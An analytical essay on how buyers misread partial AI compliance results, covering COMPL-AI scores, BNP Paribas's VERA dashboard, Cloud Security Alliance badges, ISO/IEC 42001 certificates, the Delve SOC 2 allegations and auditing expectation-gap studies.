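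COMPL-AI has since changed. By March 2026, the project's code page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), listed benchmarks under nine headings, with none for copyright, privacy, training data or traceability. The developers were still updating the suite, and they warn users not to compare old and new scores directly, even on the same benchmark. Removing copyright, privacy and traceability from Claude 3 Opus's ten scores would raise its average from 0.79 to 0.84 without any change in the model.

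### Measuring a model and reading the measurement

Even sound scores can mislead someone who doesn't know what they include. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) treat measuring a model and interpreting the measurement as separate problems, and argue that researchers have worked mostly on measuring. VERA is a dashboard built for the French bank BNP Paribas and based on COMPL-AI's requirements. At the bank, engineers run the tests but business managers approve the deployments.

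Ten of the bank's staff answered six factual questions about an evaluation from its raw files, then six matched questions using the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 of 60 to 42 of 60. The largest gain was in counting how many requirements fell into each verdict band, which one person got right from the files and nine from the dashboard. But correct counts of how many benchmarks had run fell from seven to three. With ten people that drop could be chance, and nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff VERA is meant for. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the raw log lists benchmarks line by line, while the dashboard groups them under requirements. Unlike most research on the expectation gap, this study looked at people reading AI test results.

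VERA's summary has a gauge at the top, the "Trust Factor", which combines scores for four requirements: resistance to cyberattack (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). If a run leaves one out, VERA scales up the other weights so they still total 100%. The model Mistral 7B scored 67 out of 100, just short of the green band, which starts at 70. Its weakest result was 0.50 for resistance to cyberattack. Without that test, the same formula would have given it 76, which is in the green band.

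About 35 of the 67 points came from robustness and privacy, on which all four models in the trial got identical scores. A simplified check had replaced the proper robustness test. For privacy, the software scanned a collection of invented bank documents instead of the model.

Quériaux and colleagues call the gauge a navigational summary, not a verdict. The dashboard also displays coverage, flags substitute tests, and marks five requirements as attestations so that nobody confuses human statements with measurements. The researchers added the flag for substitute tests after a reviewer at the bank mistook a substitute score for a real one. Readers can find most of what the gauge leaves out by opening the details, but not if they receive only the number 67.

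### What 100% on 16 of 40 requirements establishes

Suppose a framework has 40 requirements, a tool tests 16 of them, and a system passes all 16. The screen shows 100%. Let c be the coverage, here 16/40 or 0.4, and p the share of tests passed, here 1. If the tests are accurate, the share of all requirements that the system meets lies between

pc and pc + (1 − c)

The lower figure applies if the system fails every untested requirement, and the upper one applies if it meets them all. Here the range is 40% to 100%. For the hiring program, with c = 0.5 and p = 0.94, the same formula gives the earlier range of 47% to 97%.

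Real tests make mistakes, and readers usually have some prior idea of how good a system is. Suppose that each requirement has a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others. Suppose also that a test passes 95% of requirements that are met and 30% of those that are not, so that three in ten unmet requirements get a false pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a requirement is met, given that the system passed the test for it, is

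(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.855 / 0.885 ≈ 0.966

A pass thus raises confidence in one tested requirement from 90% to about 96.6%. The 24 untested requirements stay at 90%. The chance that the system meets all 40 rises from

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5% to 0.966¹⁶ × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 4.6%

The tests raise the chance that the system meets all 16 tested requirements from about 19% to 58%. The "100%" score is somewhat high as an estimate of the share of requirements met, since the expected share is now about 93%. It is badly misleading if readers take it to mean that the system complies with the framework, because the chance of that is still less than 5%.

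With these numbers, wider coverage would help more than better tests. If the 16 tests never made a mistake, the chance that all 40 requirements are met would still be only 8%, because 24 requirements would remain untested. If the tool instead applied its imperfect tests to all 40 requirements and the system passed every one, the chance would be about 25%. If each test were a weak proxy that mostly checked whether a document exists, and so passed 70% of unmet requirements, 16 passes would raise the chance to only 2.3%. All of these inputs are invented, and a different starting figure would change the results a great deal, but the untested requirements would still limit the conclusion.

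### When one requirement is evidence about another

The calculation assumed that requirements are independent, which is probably too harsh. The same company writes the documentation, trains the staff and secures the system, and a company that does some of this well may do the rest well too. If so, results on different requirements are correlated, and a pass on one is some evidence about the untested ones.

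Suppose half of all suppliers are careful and meet each requirement with a probability of 98%, while the other half are careless and meet each with a probability of 82%, so the average is still 90%. After a supplier passes 16 tests in a row, the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to about 87%. The chance that it meets any one untested requirement rises from 90% to about 96%, and the chance that it meets all 40 rises from 22% to 48%. Correlation between requirements makes the result much more informative, but full compliance is still slightly less likely than not.

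A vendor could defend its headline on these grounds, but it would need evidence that systems meeting the tested requirements also tend to meet the untested ones. That may not hold, because checkers tend to cover what is easy to automate, and a company can prepare for the parts it knows a tool will test. In COMPL-AI's results, larger models tended to be both more capable and more robust, but Qwen1.5-72B, which had the fifth-highest capability score of the 12 models, came last on both fairness and interpretability. Guldimann and colleagues conclude that working on capabilities does not by itself bring a model closer to meeting the Act's other requirements.

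### From the report to the headline

A score loses context each time someone repeats it. LatticeFlow published a leaderboard within days of the COMPL-AI paper, although the paper had said that a public leaderboard was not the purpose. A Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2024) reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or more, with Claude 3 Opus highest at 0.89. The 0.89 is higher than either average in the paper, 0.79 or 0.82, and the story did not explain how LatticeFlow calculated it or how many requirements it covered. The story did give some of the low scores, such as 0.46 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on discriminatory output. It also quoted the European Commission calling the tool a "first step" towards technical requirements, and noted that the Commission cannot verify external tools.

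LatticeFlow's marketing makes a stronger claim than the research. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance* offers "hard evidence to prove compliance" and presents COMPL-AI as a way to evaluate a model's compliance with the Act, "welcomed by the EU AI Office". The first phrase describes the company's commercial platform, which covers more than COMPL-AI, so it does not directly contradict the footnote. But a customer who reads only the marketing page would expect something the researchers said they could not provide.

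Other testers get very different numbers for what sounds like the same thing. In June 2026, *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the best model complied in only 54% of scenarios in tests by the Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch non-profit. According to SecurityBrief UK, the ten scenarios came from the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, and tested whether a model would act unlawfully when it had the chance, for instance by manipulating someone. Aithos also tested newer models than COMPL-AI did, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. But "0.89" and "54%" can both appear in a headline about compliance with EU law, and a reader cannot tell from either figure which parts of the law the testers examined.

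### A badge for a self-assessment

Some marks are based on what a company reports about itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good cloud security practice, keeps a public registry where companies can post answers to its standard questionnaires. In June 2025 it launched Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses AI to grade those answers, and that November extended it to AI providers. A company whose answers reach the passing score gets a badge next to its listing.

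According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the badge means that the self-assessment met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The grader reads a description of the company's controls. If the supplier of the hiring program wrote a full and clear account of a human override that no recruiter has ever used, the software would have only that account to assess. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the badge as the product of automated validation "without a third-party audit". In *Valid-AI-ted*, the organisation's chief executive, Reavis (2025), called the service a "quality check" for self-assessments and added that corporate risk teams were already asking how the badge could improve their checks on suppliers.

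Those teams see less than the supplier does. When the service launched for cloud providers, the Cloud Security Alliance privately sent the company that had submitted the answers a detailed report with a grade for each question, while the public saw the badge. A buyer can read the answers in the registry but cannot tell from the badge which ones scored badly or whether the company passed on its first attempt. Members of the organisation could submit as often as they liked, and others could revise and resubmit up to ten times. The badge does not show whether a company used those resubmissions to fix real weaknesses or to improve its wording until it passed.

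The grading still has some value, because a vague or half-empty questionnaire is of little use to a buyer, and software that rejects it saves a person from having to do so. But when the badge appears in a sales presentation without the registry entry, people can easily take a mark for a well-written self-assessment as a sign of good security.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate rests on stronger evidence because independent auditors carry out the assessment. According to DQS's *ISO 42001 Explained*, a certification body such as DQS audits a company's AI management system in two stages, issues a certificate if the system conforms to the standard, and checks on it periodically afterwards. In the first stage, according to *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* by ERM CVS, another certifier, auditors review how the company assesses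 AI risk and who is accountable for it. In the second, they test how these arrangements work in practice, including whether they match the AI systems the company has deployed. ERM CVS adds that the company must be recertified every three years.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is aimed at the development and deployment of individual AI systems, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out. Auditors could properly certify the hiring program's supplier for having a procedure to test for bias, people responsible for it and records of its use, even if the current version of the program still ranks women too low. The certificate has some bearing on that risk, since a company that tests for bias is more likely to find it, but the certificate doesn't include the test results.

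An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only within a stated scope. A sample scope statement in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* covers the management system "governing ABC Corp's role as an AI Service/Product Provider". AI that ABC Corp uses to recruit its own staff might well fall outside that scope. A buyer who sees only "ISO 42001 certified" on a website cannot tell whether the certificate covers it.

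| Mark | What it is based on | Who assesses it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPL-AI score | A language model's outputs on benchmarks | Software | The product built on the model, and every requirement without a benchmark |
| Valid-AI-ted badge | The company's own answers to a questionnaire | AI software | Whether the answers are true |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, records and practices within a stated scope | An independent certification body | How a particular system behaves, and anything outside the scope |

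Certifiers sometimes describe the certificate more broadly than the audit warrants. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* says the certificate demonstrates a company's "commitment" to safe, responsible and ethical AI, which is vague but roughly defensible. BSI (2025), the British standards body, also sells certification, and its brochure tells prospective customers that the certificate signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". An audit of a management system can show that a company follows its own procedures and that these conform to the standard, but not that its use of AI is as ethical as it could be.

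Companies can also combine the marks. When the Cloud Security Alliance introduced "STAR for AI Level 2" in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a self-assessment that had passed Valid-AI-ted. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify. The two parts complement each other, since auditors have examined the management system and the questionnaire covers specific controls. But a single "Level 2" label covers both, and a buyer who knows independent auditors were involved could easily assume that they had checked the questionnaire answers too.

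## How buyers read a partial result

The supplier of the hiring program can pass on its result in several forms, and the buyer learns a different amount about the 50 untested requirements from each. The readers in this table are typical of a large company, but at a small one the same person may handle everything.

| What the buyer gets | Who usually writes it | Who usually reads it | What it reveals about untested requirements |
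|---|---|---|---|
| Badge or score | The checker's vendor | The manager who wants the product | Nothing, unless the coverage appears beside it |
| Trust page (a public web page listing a supplier's safeguards and certificates) | The supplier, often from a vendor's template | Managers and procurement staff | Very little, because it lists what the supplier says it has |
| Questionnaire answers | The supplier | Security or compliance reviewers | Whatever the buyer thinks to ask |
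| Summary | The supplier or an assessor | Procurement staff and reviewers | Whatever the writer chose to include |
| Full report | An assessor, or the checker | Specialist reviewers, if anyone | The list of tests, which a reader can compare with the framework |

Companies treat SOC 2 reports as confidential, so a buyer normally has to ask for one. The report opens with the auditor's scope and conclusion. The company's management then vouches for the contents and describes its systems, and after that the auditor lists each control with its test and result. A buyer who stops at the conclusion will miss any control that the auditor could not test. AI compliance checkers have no common report layout, so a buyer has to learn how each vendor's report is organized.

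Published counts of how often buyers open the full report are hard to find. DeepDelver (2026) is an anonymous author who worked for a customer of Delve, a company that sells software for preparing security audits. In a first-hand account, *Delve*, they wrote that quite a few large companies never looked at the SOC 2 report or the trust page and "just tick some internal box", while others demanded proof of what it claimed. This is one seller's impression, without numbers, in an article written to attack Delve, but it suggests that buyers differ a great deal.

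### An experiment with limited assurance

The evidence is better on what people conclude after reading a report, although it comes from sustainability reporting rather than AI. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 110 auditors with 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. The auditors worked at large accounting firms and averaged 8.7 years of experience, and 58% had worked on sustainability engagements. Of the students, 59% had some investing experience.

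Everyone read about an invented electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water. The company had published a five-year target for cutting water use, with a graph showing it had beaten the current year's target, and had chosen to have an auditor examine the disclosure. Half of the design varied the auditor's report. In one version, the auditor gave reasonable assurance and an opinion. In the other, the auditor gave limited assurance and wrote that the work was substantially less in scope and did not lead to an opinion.

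The researchers also varied the reporting approach, so that the company reported either on six topics, mainly for investors, or on 28 topics, for a wider public. Two levels of assurance, two reporting approaches and two kinds of participant gave a 2×2×2 design with eight groups, and each person saw only one version. Before giving their views, participants had to answer questions about the level of assurance and the reporting approach. Anyone who got these wrong received feedback and had to try again.

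Participants then rated, from 1 to 11, how sure they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete. Their confidence score is the average of the three ratings.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students trusted limited assurance less than reasonable assurance (p = 0.003 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction), but they lowered their confidence by only about half as much as the auditors did. They were more confident than the auditors when the report gave limited assurance (p = 0.040), with no detectable difference between the groups when it gave reasonable assurance (p = 0.665). The reporting approach did not significantly affect either group's confidence.

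The gap of 0.69 points is modest, about a third of a standard deviation within each group. A one-tailed test of whether the gap was wider for limited than for reasonable assurance gave p = 0.042, which would be about 0.08 on a two-tailed test that counts differences in either direction. This is one experiment with a result near the usual threshold of 0.05, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

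Bhaskar and colleagues measured the students' overconfidence against the auditors' confidence, because nobody knows how much trust a limited assurance report deserves. They describe this benchmark as a record of what auditors believe, not as the right answer. The two groups were also given different roles to imagine, which could explain some of the gap. The auditors were to suppose that their own firm had done the work, and the students that they might invest in the company.

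### What carries over to buyers of AI

The experiment's attention checks showed that the students had taken in the warning that the work was smaller in scope. They still adjusted less than the auditors, so carelessness is not a good explanation. A buyer who sees only "94% compliant" has had no such warning and may make a larger error. The experiment did not measure the difference, because it had no group that saw a bare score or a disclosure with no assurance.

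A bigger difference is that limited assurance is less thorough throughout, which usually isn't true of a checker's result. The auditor in the experiment looked at the whole water disclosure, but less thoroughly, whereas the checker in the hiring example may test 50 requirements well and not test the other 50 at all. Of the three questions, the one about completeness comes closest to this, though it was about whether the company had left anything out, not whether the auditor had.

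When we combine the published group averages for limited assurance, the students are only 0.22 points above the auditors on completeness, compared with 0.89 on accuracy and 0.95 on "fairly stated". The researchers did not test these differences separately, so the differences may be noise. If they are real, people may be quicker to suspect that something is missing than to doubt what they are shown. That would be mildly encouraging for AI buyers, provided that something in the result prompts them to ask what is missing.

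The students also seemed to read the choice of assurance as a sign of the managers' character. They rated managers who had paid for reasonable assurance as somewhat more credible on sustainability, although this result was marginal (p = 0.060). The auditors' view of the managers did not depend on the level of assurance. An AI buyer might similarly treat a badge as a sign that the supplier takes the law seriously. That inference is reasonable if badges are hard to earn, but not if a supplier can get one by rewriting its questionnaire answers.

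### Misread words and unread reports

Professional readers misunderstand assurance reports too, according to evidence from financial audits. In *Comments on Discussion Paper*, a 2021 letter to the IAASB, a committee of American accounting academics (Schaefer, Brown and colleagues) describes focus groups that Gray, Turner, Coram and Mock reported in 2011. The groups included finance directors, auditors, bankers, analysts and non-professional investors. The people who used accounts to make decisions often misinterpreted the common terms "reasonable assurance", "materiality" and "sampling" in the auditor's report.

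Each of these terms limits what the auditor promises. Reasonable assurance stops short of certainty, materiality leaves out errors too small to affect a reader's decision, and sampling means the auditor checks only some items. A reader who misses all three will think a clean report means someone checked everything and found it correct. In a 1994 survey by Epstein and Geiger, which Schaefer and colleagues also cite, 71% of investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material misstatement due to fraud.

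Sampling and materiality have counterparts in AI assessment. A checker that sends a hiring program 500 invented applications is sampling, and a pass is evidence about how the program handles applications like those 500. If the vendor reports only failures above some threshold, it has decided which failures are material, though it probably doesn't use that word.

The non-professional investors in the focus groups got their financial data from secondary sources and did not look for the auditor's report. Schaefer and colleagues take this as a sign that better wording in the report may not reach such people. The same would hold for a manager who learns the hiring program's score from a sales presentation.

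Research on AI labels covers readers who see only a mark. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels indicating that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about model performance.

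The participants were members of the public, not corporate buyers. The survey measured whether a label raises trust, but not whether that trust matches what the auditors examined. If a label covering half of a framework raised trust as much as one covering all of it, that would be direct evidence of an expectation gap. The trial of the VERA dashboard at BNP Paribas came closer to testing comprehension, but none of its participants was making a purchasing decision.

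### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a dispute over Delve, a compliance software company, gave an unusual view of how companies use compliance results when selling to each other. The dispute concerns SOC 2 and other security and privacy frameworks, not assessments of AI systems. Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Delve sold software that it said used AI to get customers through audits quickly.

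The dispute began in December 2025, when an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been public. The sender also called the reports fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false. In his reply, which DeepDelver reproduces, he wrote, "I personally assure you that you are in compliance".

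DeepDelver's article followed in March. It mainly alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence of events that never happened, such as board meetings, and that it wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, which audit firms then signed without real checks. It also alleges that Delve skipped major requirements while telling customers they had reached 100% compliance. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports another of the allegations, that some conclusions existed before the examination period had ended.

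The most often repeated claim is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver counted two sentences that each appeared in 493 of the 494 files, a stock sentence about security software and an odd one about cloud infrastructure. Shared sentences do not prove that whole reports match. DeepDelver also argues that the reports differed only in a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, but supports this with side-by-side examples rather than a count.

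A less famous finding is harder to explain away. Of the leaked reports, 259 were of the type in which an auditor tests controls over a period of time. In all 259, the auditor concluded that the same four controls could not be tested, and gave the same reason for each control every time. For one control, the reason was that the company had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles. Even if each company independently had a 99% chance of making no such change, the chance that all 259 made none would be only about 7%. With a more realistic 80%, it would be practically zero.

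In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing reports. It said it collects information and provides a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that overlap between reports was expected because many customers adopt the same controls, and that the ready-made minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit. If the leaked files were drafts and auditors later replaced the stock conclusions, the 259 identical passages would be much weaker evidence. Comparing the drafts with the final reports would largely settle the question.

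Delve then partly changed its position. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free new audits, dropped some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation involving the auditors' work. Kaushik still rejected the allegations, calling them a mix of invention and data taken out of context, and said someone had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal the files.

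The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory by 9 April 2026. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, had announced that they were moving to rival platforms. A lawsuit, discussed with the other court cases below, also names Delve.

### False evidence and missing tests

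Most of what DeepDelver alleges is an extreme kind of what Porter's scheme calls deficient performance, not an expectation gap caused by partial coverage. If an auditor's report describes tests that nobody carried out, the reader has understood the report correctly, but the report is false. If a checker does test the 50 of 100 requirements it was designed to test, the error arises when someone reads its result as covering all 100. Reading the small print would protect a buyer from that misreading but not from a false report.

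The charge about "100% compliance" falls partly under the second problem. If Delve skipped requirements and told customers that they were fully compliant, it presented a partial result as complete. That would be a false statement about coverage, which is different from inventing evidence or honestly reporting a partial scope.

A buyer may be unable to tell these cases apart from a single report. "This control could not be tested because no customer left during the period" is a proper note on the limits of an audit. It becomes suspicious only when the same note appears in 259 reports, and a buyer normally has one. However, each of the 259 drafts also stated that a control about having cybersecurity insurance could not be tested because no cyber incidents had occurred. Whether a company has insurance does not depend on incidents, so if that line survived into the final reports, a careful reader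 of the table of tests could have questioned it.

The case's best evidence about reliance on the reports does not depend on whether the fraud charges are true. Defending the reports to customers, Kaushik wrote that many of them used the reports as "a core pillar of trust" with large companies and federal institutions. DeepDelver admits that the author's company chose Delve partly because better-known companies had, adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, and kept quiet when those inaccuracies reached buyers. These admissions are somewhat easier to believe because they embarrass the author.

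DeepDelver's description of the sales process also shows how several documents can repeat one unsupported claim. Before the company had done any work, its trust page listed a full set of safeguards, including a simulated data recovery that it never carried out. When buyers sent questionnaires, Delve's software filled in about 70% of the answers, drawing on the template policies. A buyer could therefore find the same safeguard on the trust page, in the policy and in the questionnaire answer, and take this as three pieces of evidence, even though all three came from a template. Kaushik cites the 70% as proof that the product's AI works, but does not address whether the answers were correct.

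None of this establishes that Delve's customers had poor security. Scape, a software company that used Delve, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve, and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. A buyer who relied on such a report has lost a reason for confidence and needs other evidence to find out whether that confidence was justified.

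### The report as a first filter

An experienced buyer might think much of this worry is misplaced, because nobody competent takes a SOC 2 report or a compliance score as proof. Such a buyer would use it as an easy way to drop suppliers who cannot produce even that much, and do the real review afterwards. DeepDelver's account partly supports this view. The stricter buyers asked to see the latest risk assessment and the penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. The company had never had a penetration test, its risk assessment was a template, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

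A made-up example shows when such a filter works. Suppose 60 of 100 suppliers are sound and 40 are weak, and 95% of the sound ones but only half of the weak ones can produce a good report. The filter leaves 57 sound suppliers and 20 weak ones, so a buyer who picks at random from these gets a sound supplier 74% of the time. If a second buyer first runs a review that catches 80% of the remaining weak suppliers and rejects no sound ones, four weak suppliers are left and the chance of picking a sound one rises to 93%.

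Now suppose any supplier can get a good report, because the tests are too easy or the evidence is false. The first buyer's chance falls to 60%, the same as picking blindly, while the second buyer's falls only to 88%. Buyers who treat the report as a filter are therefore fairly well protected against bad reports, and most of the harm falls on those who treat it as a box to tick.

The number of buyers in each group is unknown, and experience does not guarantee that a buyer belongs to the careful one. The focus groups that misread audit terms included bankers and analysts. Schaefer and colleagues also cite a 1988 study by Campbell and Mutchler of going-concern opinions, which auditors issue when they doubt that a company can stay in business. Bank lending officers, who read accounts as part of their job, thought auditors issued these opinions out of a duty to warn readers of financial distress,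 but auditors said they issued them because assets might not be recoverable.

Familiarity probably helps. The MBA students in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment matched the auditors on reasonable assurance, the kind that comes with every public company's accounts, but misjudged the less familiar kind. The researchers also cite recent work suggesting that the gap for ordinary audits is shrinking. Buyers of AI have had only a few years to get used to compliance checkers.

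The other half of the defence is that buyers pay less or ask for stronger contract terms when the evidence is thin. To do that accurately, they need to know how thin it is. A buyer who knows that the checker tested 50 of 100 requirements can ask the supplier for a warranty on the other 50, or for a lower price. A buyer who sees only "94% compliant" and distrusts such figures in general can only apply the same discount to every supplier. That penalises a supplier whose checker tested all 100 requirements, and gives it little reason to pay for the extra tests.

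## Whether disclaimers and scope statements correct the misreading

The vendor whose checker rated the hiring program "94% compliant" could print under that result, "For information only. This result does not establish legal compliance." The disclaimer is true, and it may help the vendor in court. It protects the buyer from a misreading only if the buyer sees it, understands it, lowers their estimate of how compliant the program is, and then acts differently, such as by asking which requirements the checker did not test.

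A disclaimer can lose much of its effect before it changes what buyers do. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 buyers receive the result and 70% of them pass each step. Then 70 see the disclaimer, 49 understand it, 34 lower their estimate of what the result shows, and 24 act differently. If the vendor put the disclaimer where every buyer saw it, only 34 would act differently. Even if 90% passed each step, about a third of the buyers would act as they would have without the disclaimer.

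Buyers who do lower their estimate may not lower it enough. Suppose all 100 buyers initially believe that the program meets 94% of the requirements, while a well-informed buyer would estimate 80%. If the 34 who adjust move only halfway, to 87%, the average estimate falls to about 91.6%. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, students adjusted for limited assurance roughly half as much as auditors did.

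### How many readers notice

An experiment on audit reports suggests how many readers fail at the first step. Coram and Wang (2020), in *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision*, recruited 240 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read an auditor's report on a fictional airline, and 157 of them also read an extract from an accounting standard. A later question was only for those given the extract, and the others were told to skip it. However, 48 of the 157 left the question blank, and 29 of the other 83 answered it. Almost a third of the sample therefore responded incorrectly, although participants rated themselves 7.4 out of 10 on average for how often they read the audit report before investing.

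People doing a 15-minute task for a small payment have less reason to concentrate than a buyer about to sign a contract. But even investors with their own money at stake don't always read the audit report. *Does the Amended Audit Report Minimize the Audit Expectation Gap?* (Akther, Moniruzzaman and Liceran-Gutierrez, 2025) cites a 2009 study in which 47% of the people who used company accounts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand seldom or never read the auditor's opinion.

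### What AI Act checkers tell their users

Tao and colleagues ran six invented AI systems through the eight questionnaire-based AI Act checkers in their study and found disclaimers for all but two, AI Act Conformity Check and the checker from ARQNXS. The ARQNXS checker is the only one of the eight that gives a compliance score, and its reports are the longest, at about 1,000 words. The researchers counted a disclaimer wherever it appeared, including on the web page around the report, so a buyer who receives only the forwarded report may not see it.

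The reports also often use cautious wording. Tao and colleagues searched all 48 for 213 words and phrases that can signal doubt, such as "may", using a list from earlier research on uncertain language. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained at least one. The share ranged from 34% for the TÜV Risk Navigator to 92% for Statworx's AI Act Quick Check, whose reports average only three sentences, and was 83% for the European Commission's own checker. In the collections of text that researchers normally use to study hedging, the share is 13% to 23%, though Tao and colleagues note that scientific prose has a different purpose and is not a matched comparison. The count is also crude, because "may" expresses doubt in "this duty may apply" but not in "you may not sell this system".

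Some hedging is right, since a checker cannot know every relevant fact. Tao and colleagues object that readers often can't tell whether the doubt comes from a missing fact or from the law itself. Suppose the hiring program's report says, "The system may need stronger protection against errors." The supplier may have forgotten to upload its test results, and could resolve the doubt quickly by providing them. Or it may have uploaded everything, and the doubt remains because the Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without defining them. The buyer should ask the supplier for the results in the first case and consult a lawyer in the second, but can't tell from the sentence which case applies.

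Hedging on this scale also does little to help buyers compare systems. The six invented systems included a program that screens job applicants and an email spam filter. If a checker hedges as heavily about the spam filter as about the hiring program, a buyer can't tell from the hedges which one needs more care. Tao and colleagues suggest that a checker should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it. They did not test this design on users.

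Even a reader who takes the caution seriously may not know what to do next. The 48 reports contained 220 sentences with words like "must", "should" or "need", and only 52 of those gave an instruction. Most of the rest named a legal duty without explaining how to meet it.

Tao and colleagues conclude that relying on today's checkers "may foster a false sense of compliance". The worry is reasonable, but their study examined reports and did not test how readers interpret them. The direct evidence on whether explanations change what readers believe comes mostly from financial auditing.

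### Longer explanations in audit reports

Auditing standard-setters have repeatedly tried to narrow the expectation gap by adding explanations to the auditor's report. For example, a revision of ISA 700, the IAASB's standard on the wording of the report, took effect at the end of 2006. It required auditors to explain management's responsibilities, their own responsibilities, and what an audit involves.

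Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, tested those explanations on German auditors and on users of accounts (financial analysts and students). Everyone read a summary of a company's accounts with either the full auditor's report, including the new explanations, or only the auditor's opinion. They then answered questions about who was responsible for what and how reliable the accounts were. Auditors and users largely agreed about management's responsibilities and the accounts' reliability, but they disagreed strongly about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not narrow the gap.

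Gold and colleagues suggest that the opinion alone may tell users enough. That could be true of reliability, on which the two groups agreed, but it does not explain well why they disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, one of the things the new text was meant to clarify. The explanation also would not apply to AI compliance checkers, which are still new to their readers.

A later reform added key audit matters, short passages about the parts of the audit that needed the most attention. The IAASB hoped they would help narrow the gap. Coram and Wang's experiment tested this with three versions of the airline's report. One had no key audit matter, and the other two had one about the value of unused frequent-flyer points. In one of these two, the passage and the accounting extract stressed management's judgment, while in the other they described a precise rule under which specialists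 calculate the value from past behaviour.

Having a key audit matter made no significant difference to how much responsibility people assigned to the auditor (p = 0.90) or how reliable they thought the accounts were (p = 0.14). But the kind of key audit matter did seem to affect reliability. These are the average ratings, where 10 means "strongly agree":

| Statement | No key audit matter | Judgment-based | Rule-based |
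|---|---|---|---|
| The company is free from fraud | 7.67 | 7.31 | 8.96 |
| The accounts comply with accepted practice | 9.35 | 8.94 | 9.63 |
| The accounts are free of material misstatements | 8.02 | 8.20 | 8.82 |
| The value given for unused points is credible | 8.08 | 7.97 | 9.06 |

People who read about the precise rule were more confident than people who read about judgment. The difference was clearest for fraud, which the passage did not mention. Coram and Wang conclude that this kind of disclosure widens the expectation gap.

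The way Coram and Wang excluded participants is a problem for that comparison. They dropped anyone who seemed to have misread the materials, which left 138 of the 240 participants. They removed 19 people from the judgment-based group for rating the accounting standard 9 or 10 for clarity, but only two from the rule-based group, for rating it 0 or 1. People who give high marks to everything were therefore more likely to be dropped from the judgment-based group, which would lower its averages. The comparison with the group that had no key audit matter is less exposed to this bias. In that comparison, a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the rule-based group's lead on the fraud question at more than three standard errors. Coram and Wang did not report that test, so the result is only tentative evidence that the effect is real.

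If the effect is real, a compliance checker vendor that describes precisely how it ran its 50 tests, to be open about their limits, might also make buyers more confident about the other 50 requirements.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Other studies have found that longer reports do some good. Quick's review includes several, mostly surveys:

| Study | Readers | What longer or reworded reports did |
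|---|---|---|
| Hatherly and colleagues (1991) | MBA students in the UK | Changed readers' views, but also raised expectations about matters the report did not mention |
| Monroe and Woodliff (1994) | Six groups in Australia, including auditors and shareholders | Removed some differences between auditors and users and created new ones |
| Innes and colleagues (1997) | Auditors and MBA students in the UK | Narrowed the gap overall, but moved some views further from the auditors' |
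| Leung and Chau (2001) | Bankers and auditors in Hong Kong | Narrowed differences on matters the report dealt with, but might widen the gap in the long run |
| Manson and Zaman (2001) | Auditors, finance directors, analysts and bankers in the UK | Worked for the issues the report dealt with |

Together, these results suggest that an explanation can correct a belief about its subject while leaving related beliefs unchanged or even making them less accurate. Hatherly and colleagues' result is a halo effect, in which readers give a report that looks more thorough credit for things it never covered. This effect would be especially harmful for a partial AI assessment because it would reinforce the buyer's original misreading.

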